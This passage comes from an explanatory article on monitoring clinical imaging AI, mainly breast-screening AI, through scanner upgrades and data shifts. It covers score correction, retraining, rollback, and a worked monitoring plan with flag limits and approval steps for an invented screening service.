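In the simulated upgrade, the program used the previous two weeks of images to correct each new week. In the first week after an upgrade, all of those images are from before it, so the program does not correct for the change. In the second week, half of them are. A hospital that knows the date of the upgrade should discard the images from before it and start collecting again.

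The lead researcher and several others worked for Kheiron, which had a commercial interest in such a tool. Independent tests of a commercial AI during a real upgrade would be much stronger evidence than their simulations with a research model.

### What the correction can hide

The method assumes that disease is about as common in the recent group as in the reference group. Suppose a hospital uses an AI with 90% sensitivity and specificity to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Normally 10 of every 100 patients have pneumonia, and the AI flags 18 patients, half of them correctly. In an epidemic, the number with pneumonia doubles to 20, and the AI flags 26 patients, 18 of whom have pneumonia. The method would force the number of flags back to 18, and some of the eight patients no longer flagged would have pneumonia.

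The effect is smaller for rare diseases. If cancer became twice as common in the hypothetical service, flags would rise only from 110 to about 116 per 1,000 screens. But the correction would still hide the increase in any chart of the corrected scores, so the service should keep charting the original scores.

The correction also can't repair a poor ranking, because it doesn't change the order of the cases. If an upgrade left only four of eight cancers among the 110 highest scores, the correction would return the flag rate to 11% and the dashboard would show a successful repair, but half of the cancers would still go unflagged.

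Roschewitz and colleagues advise against using their method automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days so that a person can look for other explanations. If the new disease frequency is known, the hospital can resample the reference set to match it. Regular audits are still necessary.

### Corrections for other causes

A real change in disease frequency needs a different correction. If an AI gives a true probability, the usual method adjusts its odds:

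new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)],

where π is the share of patients with the disease. Suppose the AI gives a patient a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 0.25. If pneumonia rises from 10% to 20% of patients, the odds become 0.25 × 0.25 ÷ 0.111, or 0.56, which is a probability of 36%.

If a scanner upgrade had raised everyone's scores, this formula could raise them again. The later program by Roschewitz and colleagues is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) adds that a change in disease frequency affects the choice of threshold and the measurement of performance as well as the probabilities.

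Models that predict risk from patient records often need only a simple adjustment based on recent outcomes. Guan and colleagues describe updating an intercept, which raises or lowers all the predicted risks, and a slope, which spreads them out or draws them together. This works while the model still ranks patients reliably, but not if the relationship between the measurements and the disease has changed.

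*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) shows the kind of error that such an adjustment could fix. The model predicts which children the hospital will admit. With weekly retraining, its calibration intercept was 0.034, close to the ideal of zero, and its expected calibration error was 0.031. Without retraining, the intercept was 0.321 and the error was 0.052. By the usual convention, that intercept means the true odds of admission were about 38% higher than the model predicted. Updating the model's intercept alone might have removed much of this error with far less work than retraining every week.

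*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a way to correct for a new scanner using one slide instead of weeks of new cases. The method learns from slides that were each scanned on two or more scanners. Given a slide from a new scanner, it uses some regions to estimate the scanner's effect on the rest, without being told which scanner was used. The researchers also swap in regions from another slide scanned on the same machine to test whether the slide itself adds useful information. If the method proves reliable in routine work, a laboratory could correct its results from the first slide after replacing a scanner.

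### Retraining

If the AI has lost its ability to rank cases, its manufacturer may have to retrain it. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025) describes several ways to retrain an AI that identifies skin conditions. The developers can retrain it on old cases, resampled to match the new clinic's mix of conditions, or add new examples of rare conditions. They can also retrain only the model's final layer, which is much faster.

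Labelling new images is usually the slowest part of retraining. Ong and colleagues avoided much of this work for another eye-scan model, which worked on one manufacturer's scanner but made mistakes on scans from an older device. They had the original model label the older device's scans, then trained a second model on those labels while deliberately distorting the images. In their example, the second model outlined the scan accurately. The second model can also learn the first one's errors, so experts still need to check its results.

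Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model learns from new data but gets worse at what it could do before. If the invented service's supplier retrained the AI only on images from the upgraded machine, it might start missing cancers in images from the other four. The training data should include images from both versions of the software.

Retraining after every change isn't worthwhile. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that predicts deaths among patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The researchers detected no shift in the data after two of the hospitals introduced a more sensitive troponin test in 2015. Changes in how often another hospital ordered two other blood tests did cause a shift, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The researchers propose updating the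 model when monitoring detects a shift. In a simulated run, this improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Automatic retraining can restore lost performance, but it is risky if the trigger is too sensitive. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system in which language models test an imaging AI and retrain it if any performance measure falls by more than 5%. The system retrained 8 of 18 models. In one model, sensitivity for one of two categories had fallen by 41%, and retraining restored it to within about 2% of its original level.

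However, the researchers compared earlier and later patients in only one of the five datasets. They split the other four at random, and those accounted for six of the eight retrained models. The system was therefore mostly reacting to chance differences between samples, as Tzanis and Klontzas largely acknowledge. In a hospital, unnecessary retraining would introduce new errors without fixing anything. Tzanis and Klontzas also say a person should approve each update.

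### A retrained AI in Moscow

Celsus, a Russian mammography product, shows how repeated testing and retraining can work. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues (2025) tested it before allowing it into Moscow's hospitals. To pass, Celsus needed an AUC of at least 0.81, and no measure could be more than 10% below the developer's claim.

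The first version failed, with an AUC of 0.73 and a sensitivity of 62% rather than the claimed 72%. The developer spent a month adding training images and changing the network, and the next version passed with an AUC of 0.81. Two later versions reached AUCs of 0.91 and 0.94, but from the first of these to the second, specificity fell from 86% to 78% as sensitivity rose from 84% to 92%.

The tests provide weaker evidence than these figures suggest. Each used the same 100 women, half of whom had suspicious findings, so the rise in sensitivity from 84% to 92% was a difference of four women. A developer who repeatedly receives results from the same small set can gradually fit the product to it. Two of the researchers also worked for the developer.

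Vasilev and colleagues repeated the accuracy test after changes to the network, but considered it unnecessary after corrections to the code. That seems too lax, since *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* warns that even a bug fix can change how a product behaves in the clinic. Rerunning 100 stored cases takes little effort, and the scores should be identical if the correction didn't affect them.

### Withdrawing the AI from some machines

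Sometimes it is best to stop using the AI on a machine. Blum and colleagues compared their results with and without the Philips machines, assuming that every woman the AI flagged would have further tests.

| | Cancers found per 1,000 screens, two radiologists | AI alone, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All machines | 5.07 | 4.90 |
| Without Philips | 4.85 | 4.97 |

Without the Philips machines, the AI did about as well as the radiologists. The differences are well within the margin of error, but they are a reason to consider using the AI only on the other machines. The programme would then need enough radiologists to read the remaining screens without AI. It could also replace the unsuitable machines over time, but better AI performance is a poor reason to buy a mammography machine if radiologists see less on its images.

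### Tests before the AI returns to use

Brady and colleagues warn hospitals not to assume that the benefits of a manufacturer's new version will carry over to their own patients. The same caution should apply to a new threshold or a repaired data feed. The invented service could test its repaired AI as follows:

1. **Fix the version.** The supplier and the hospital record the exact model, threshold, correction and scanner software. Nobody changes any of them during the test.
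2. **Rerun the reference set.** After a rollback, the old scores should return. After retraining, the service needs a full paired test on images from every machine, including those that had no fault.
3. **Use new cases.** The test must exclude any screens that the supplier used to choose the threshold or retrain the model.
4. **Run the AI in shadow mode on the repaired machine.** In two weeks it would score about 400 screens and should flag about 44. A total below 32 or above 56 would be a reason to investigate further.
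5. **Check confirmed cancers.** If the AI flagged 44 of 50 cancers from the upgraded machine, its sensitivity would be 88%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.
6. **Approve and record the decision.** The clinical and technical owners sign it, and Yousef and colleagues recommend that every update also has a rollback plan.

The fifth step is the hardest because it takes almost eight months to collect 50 cancer cases from one machine. The supplier may be able to collect that many cases sooner from other hospitals with the same machine and software. If it can't, the service has to decide whether to go ahead with weaker evidence.

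When to bring the AI back should depend on what it does. A service could reasonably bring it back earlier if a radiologist reads every screen before seeing the AI's result, because the radiologist would still have an independent chance to find a cancer. The service should wait for the confirmed cancers before letting the AI clear any screens by itself.

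## A complete monitoring plan for one AI system

A written plan sets out in advance who may pause the AI and what number of flags is too low. A service that leaves these decisions until a fault occurs will lose days discussing them. The plan below is for the invented screening service. Its limits are based on that service's numbers, so another hospital would have to calculate its own.

### Use, risk and responsibilities

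| Item | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The AI flags mammograms for a radiologist, who reads every screen. It never clears a screen by itself. | A different use would need different limits |
| Risk level | High | A missed cancer can stay hidden for years |
| Baseline period | 1 March to 31 August 2026, separately for each machine | It gives 4,800 screens per machine, and about 192 cancers to confirm that the AI was working |
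| Clinical owner | The lead breast radiologist; a second radiologist deputises | Somebody must decide whether the AI is safe to use |
| Technical owner | The imaging data analyst; the medical physicist deputises | Somebody must run the checks and investigate alarms |
| Contact for upgrades | The equipment manager; the senior radiographer deputises | They hear of scanner upgrades first |
| Records | Scores, flags, versions, thresholds, alarms and decisions, for as long as the service uses the AI | An investigator may need data from months before the alarm |
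| Yearly drill | The technical owner plants a false fault in a copy of the data | An untested alarm may not work |
| Review of the plan | 1 October 2027, or sooner after a pause, a new AI version or a change of use | Limits and staff go out of date |

The risk level determines how much monitoring the AI needs. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American membership group that publishes free guidance, offers a way to set it. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) rates an AI as low, medium or high risk on a series of questions, three of which would apply to the screening AI as follows:

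- **Distance from the patient:** high, because a clinician uses the result when making a judgement about a patient.
- **Human review:** low, because a radiologist looks at every result before anyone acts on it.
- **Access to the training data:** high, if the supplier shares none of it.

The service shouldn't let the low rating for human review lower the overall level. When readers in Taib and colleagues' pilot study could see the AI's results, they overlooked more of the cancers it had missed.

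*AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), reports that some organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. In the invented service, one person is both the data scientist and the IT professional. Davis and colleagues suggest a similar division, with data scientists running the automatic checks and clinicians, informatics staff and IT staff watching for planned changes and handling complaints.

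### Signals and limits

| Signal | How often | Limit | First action | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number and software version in the image headers | Nightly | Any change | Hide the AI's results for that machine and start the checks for an upgrade | It finds upgrades that nobody announced |
| Screens taken but not scored | Daily | More than 2 on one machine | Trace the missing screens | It finds a broken data feed |
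| Error reports from radiologists | Daily | 3 about one machine in a week | Look at that machine's chart | Readers can see marks in odd places, which no chart shows |
| Flags on each machine | Weekly | Fewer than 9 or more than 35 in 200 screens | Too few: hide the results. Too many: warn the readers | It finds a shift on one machine |
| Flags across the service | Monthly | Fewer than 381 or more than 499 in 4,000 screens | Rerun the reference set | It finds a small change to the AI itself |
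| Share of flagged women whom each radiologist recalls | Every three months | Outside three-sigma limits | Talk to the radiologist | It may reveal too much or too little trust in the AI |
| Confirmed cancers that the AI flagged | Every six months | Fewer than 159 of 192 | Review the missed cancers with the supplier | It is the only direct check for missed disease |

The weekly charts should produce about one false alarm a year across all five machines. The technical owner has to recalculate the limits for any week with fewer than 200 screens.

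The Royal College of Radiologists divides monitoring into people (whether everyone uses the AI as intended), process (whether it handles all the right images promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). It is useful to check a draft plan against all three, because a technical team can easily fill the table with product signals and forget people and process.

A plan can also use the wrong measure of accuracy. IHI describes a model that predicts which heart failure patients will soon return to hospital. Its AUC was above the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. So the invented service should also tell its readers what share of flagged women turn out to have cancer.

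### Rules for stopping, restarting and upgrading

| Rule | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the results for one machine | Fewer than 9 flags in a week, or 2 or fewer in the first 80 screens after an upgrade. The senior radiographer on duty can do this alone. | Missing flags can hide cancers |
| Keep going with a warning | More than 35 flags in a week, for up to five working days | Extra flags take up time, but readers can see them |
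| Pause the AI everywhere | The reference set gives new scores without an approved update, or two machines have too few flags in the same week. Either owner can do this alone. | The AI itself has probably changed |
| Restart | The reference set passes, the AI flags 32 to 56 of 400 new screens in shadow mode, and it flags at least 40 of 50 confirmed cancers from machines with the same software. Both owners sign. | A normal flag rate can't show that the AI finds cancers |

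For a planned upgrade to a mammography machine, the service takes six steps:

1. **A month before, the equipment manager tells both owners, who ask the AI's supplier whether it has tested the new software.** The supplier needs time to answer.
2. **The service upgrades one machine and leaves the other four alone.** This limits any harm and keeps machines with the old software for comparison.
3. **The clinical owner tells the radiologists the date and what will change on their screens.** Otherwise they might take a missing flag for a normal result.
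4. **The technical owner hides the AI's results for that machine from the day of the upgrade.** Radiologists read every screen anyway, so this adds little work.
5. **The AI keeps running in the background, and the technical owner counts its flags after 80, 200 and 400 screens.** A large shift should be obvious after 80.
6. **If the AI passes, both owners approve its return and start a new baseline for the machine.** The old limits may no longer fit.

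### One upgrade, day by day

Suppose the manufacturer upgrades the image processing on machine 3, and the new images lower the AI's scores so that it flags 3% of screens instead of 11%. Day 1 is the first working day with the new software.

| Day | What happens | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before | The manufacturer proposes a date. The AI's supplier says it hasn't tested the new software. | The owners agree to upgrade machine 3 only |
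| 3 days before | | The clinical owner tells the radiologists that the AI will be off for machine 3 |
| Upgrade day | The machine passes the physicist's tests of dose and image quality | The technical owner hides the AI's results |
| Day 1 | The AI flags 1 of 40 screens. Chance alone would produce so few about 6% of the time. | Radiologists read the screens without the AI, and the nightly check records the new version |
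| Day 2 | The total is 2 flags in 80 screens instead of about 9, which crosses the limit | The technical owner recounts the flags and reruns the reference set, which gives its usual scores |
| Day 3 | The AI hasn't changed, so the new images are the likely cause | The owners send examples to the supplier, and the equipment manager postpones the other four upgrades |
| Day 5 | The total is 6 flags in 200 screens. Radiologists have recalled about as many women as usual. | The owners rule out a change in the women screened as the main cause |
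| Day 10 | The total is 12 flags in 400 screens | The supplier uses these scores to set a provisional threshold |
| Day 20 | With the new threshold, the AI flags 47 of the next 400 screens | The owners wait for evidence about cancers |
| Day 40 | The supplier reports that the AI flagged 44 of 50 confirmed cancers at other hospitals with the same software and threshold | Both owners sign, and the AI's results return to machine 3 |

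The count on day 2 reveals the problem, which the physicist's tests missed. No radiologist sees a misleading result, because the AI's results were already hidden. But the service goes without the AI on machine 3 for 40 working days, during which about 1,600 women are screened there, about 13 of whom have cancer. A supplier that tested the new software in advance could shorten this gap considerably.

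### If the notice never arrived

Without a notice, nobody would hide the AI's results on the day of the upgrade. The number of women affected would then depend on which later check found the fault.

| Check that finds the fault | When | Women screened on machine 3 by then | Extra cancers the AI has failed to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly check of image headers | After day 1 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Weekly chart for machine 3 | After day 5 | 200 | 0.6 |
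| Monthly chart for the whole service | After a month | 800 | 2.4 |
| Audit of confirmed cancers | After six months | 4,800 | 14 |

The header check would detect the upgrade on the first night if the manufacturer had changed the version number. If it hadn't, the weekly chart would usually raise an alarm in the first week, and would do so by the end of the second week about 98% of the time. The monthly chart would often miss the fault.

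The audit would have about a four-in-five chance of crossing its limit. By then, the service would have roughly 4,650 unflagged screens from machine 3 to reread, which would take almost 78 hours at a minute each. Radiologists would already have found some of the 14 cancers at the first reading.

The service could also count the flags on each machine every two days throughout the year, using the same limit as after an upgrade. This would produce three or four false alarms a year, which is acceptable if the machines' version numbers are unreliable.

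### What the published templates require after a change

A hospital can start from a published template, but these templates are much vaguer than the plan above about what to do after an upgrade.

| Template | After an update to the AI | After a change to a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Radiologists, 2026 | Be especially vigilant, and check performance again | The same |
| Joint Commission and CHAI, 2025 | Keep a channel open to the supplier, since an update may call for an unplanned check | No specific step |
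| American College of Radiology, 2026 | Train users again after every new version | Medical physicists help to assess the effect on the AI |

The Royal College's guidance addresses the problem most directly, with an appendix on software and scanner updates. But it leaves each department to set its own limits for action, so a department could follow the guidance and still have no numerical threshold for pausing the AI.

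The Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* covers every kind of AI in a hospital, including administrative tools. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, so its advice is influential there. Under the guidance, hospitals should treat a major loss of performance after an update as a patient safety event and record it in the system they already use for such events. The guidance notes that an AI's input data can change, but it calls for an unplanned check when the model changes.

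The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* covers responsibilities in more detail. Under it, each practice should form a governance group that keeps minutes of its decisions, including any risks it accepts and the criteria for a rollback. The practice should decide who can take an AI offline and prepare its staff to work without it. AI manufacturers should tell customers before releasing a new version. Practices should test an AI on local data when they first assess it and monitor it continuously afterwards, but the document has no explicit rule to repeat the local test after an upgrade.

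The American College of Radiology (2026) announced that its council had approved the document at that year's annual meeting. The college also runs ARCH-AI, a programme that recognises radiology departments with good AI practices. Its *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* requires a department to have a way to monitor its models and to register for Assess-AI, a national registry.

Assess-AI could be more useful after an upgrade than any of the written templates. It compares each AI's results with radiologists' reports and lets a hospital see how the same type of AI performs elsewhere. It also tracks American College of Radiology members' imaging equipment, protocols and software versions, so it could link a fall in agreement to a particular upgrade. But its labels come from reports by radiologists who may have seen the AI's results. The uses it covered in 2026 included measuring breast density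 but not detecting breast cancer, so the invented service couldn't use it for this AI.

Newer American guidance mainly covers how to organise the work. In May, CHAI (2026) released playbooks covering eight areas, including risk assessment, suppliers and training. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) has separate phases for monitoring and incident response, and includes a responsibility matrix and sample contract language. A hospital could use these documents to decide who is responsible for each task in its plan and to draft the supplier contracts.

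The Joint Commission has also launched a voluntary certificate in the responsible use of AI, for which the playbooks provide a framework. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that monitoring is one of the program's five areas, but that the program doesn't certify individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still have an AI system that fails after a scanner upgrade.

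### A shorter plan for a low-risk tool

An AI that helps patients book appointments needs far less monitoring than one that looks for cancer. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend asking how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed badly. They suggest frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and periodic ones for administrative tools.

For a booking tool, one page would be enough:

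- **Owner:** the appointments manager, with a named deputy.
- **Signals:** failed bookings and complaints, once a month.
- **Limit:** twice the usual number of either.
- **Action:** staff take bookings by telephone until the supplier has fixed the fault.
- **After an update:** someone makes ten test bookings, including one for a patient who needs an interpreter.
- **Review:** once a year, or when the tool gets a new use.

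The last line matters because a tool's risk can change even if its software doesn't. If the clinic let the booking tool decide which patients needed an urgent appointment, the tool would be doing triage and would need a full monitoring plan.

### A plan for a small hospital

A small hospital can't classify a high-risk AI system as low-risk just because it has fewer staff. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) found that existing frameworks mostly suit large academic health systems. It proposes five levels of readiness, from improvised arrangements to leading practice, so each organisation can set a realistic next target.

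A low number of screens can limit monitoring as much as a small budget. Suppose a rural clinic has one mammography machine and does 200 screens a month. It would expect only five or six flags a week, too few for a weekly chart to detect a fall even if the AI stopped flagging altogether. A monthly chart would work, with the same limits of 9 and 35 flags. But the clinic would see only about 19 women with cancer a year, too few for a useful audit of sensitivity, and would need two months to collect 400 screens after an upgrade.

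The clinic should therefore keep the checks that need no large numbers, namely the image headers, the unscored screens and the radiologists' error reports. It can get the rest from others:

- **Staff:** the American College of Radiology accepts that one person may hold several roles, and that a supplier or regional group may fill some of them.
- **Audits:** the Royal College considers a targeted manual review a good substitute on a smaller scale.
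- **Evidence about cancers:** the supplier can pool results from larger hospitals with the same machine and software.
- **Tools:** CHAI advises small health centres to explore sharing services with their peers.

A clinic that can't arrange even this much could still use the AI as a second opinion, with radiologists recording their own findings first. It shouldn't let the AI clear screening exams by itself.

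### How many hospitals monitor their AI

Hussein and colleagues cite earlier research in which most American hospitals used predictive models. About two-thirds of those hospitals checked the models for accuracy, and half checked for bias. These figures probably overstate regular monitoring, because a hospital that tested a model only once, before switching it on, could also report checking its accuracy. They also cover predictive models in general, so they may not apply to imaging AI.

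According to CHAI's presentation, which cites no source, under 30% of health systems have a formal framework for governing AI. IHI reports that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. It bases this on the experience of the organisations in its project, not on a survey.

When Radiology Business published *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, four health systems were fully connected to the registry and dozens more were joining.

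IHI calls monitoring resource-intensive but gives no hours or costs, and reliable figures are hard to find. As a rough estimate, the invented service might spend about 105 hours a year on monitoring: 26 on weekly charts, 24 on monthly reports, 30 on two audits and 25 on upgrades. This excludes building the software, which could easily take more hours than the first year of monitoring. A hospital with 20 such AI systems would need at least one full-time person unless it could automate much of the work.

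### Whether monitoring works

There is no good evidence yet that monitoring programmes find failures earlier than ordinary working practice does, or that they reduce harm to patients. The reviews that El Arab and colleagues examined consistently recommended monitoring but offered little evidence from everyday care and few common standards for methods, limits or responses. El Arab and colleagues searched only for reviews, so they could have missed a recent trial.

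The evidence comes mostly from individual cases, which show that simple checks can find real faults. At Vanderbilt, a daily check of the list of new entries revealed two failures on the day they began, and at Mayo Clinic, a count of weekly runs revealed two more. Neither hospital had a comparison group without monitoring, so nobody knows how much sooner the checks found the faults or whether any patient benefited.

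A fair test would have hospitals start monitoring on different, randomly chosen dates. Researchers could then compare how many days each fault lasted and how many patients it affected before and after monitoring began. Serious faults are uncommon at any one hospital, so the study would need many hospitals and probably several years.

In the meantime, a hospital can at least test its own plan with the yearly drill. In the invented service, the technical owner would copy a month of scores from one machine, lower them all by a fixed amount and feed them into a test version of the charts. The other staff would know the month of the drill but not the day or the machine. The owner would record when the alarm sounded, who responded, and how long they took to reach the step where they would hide the results.
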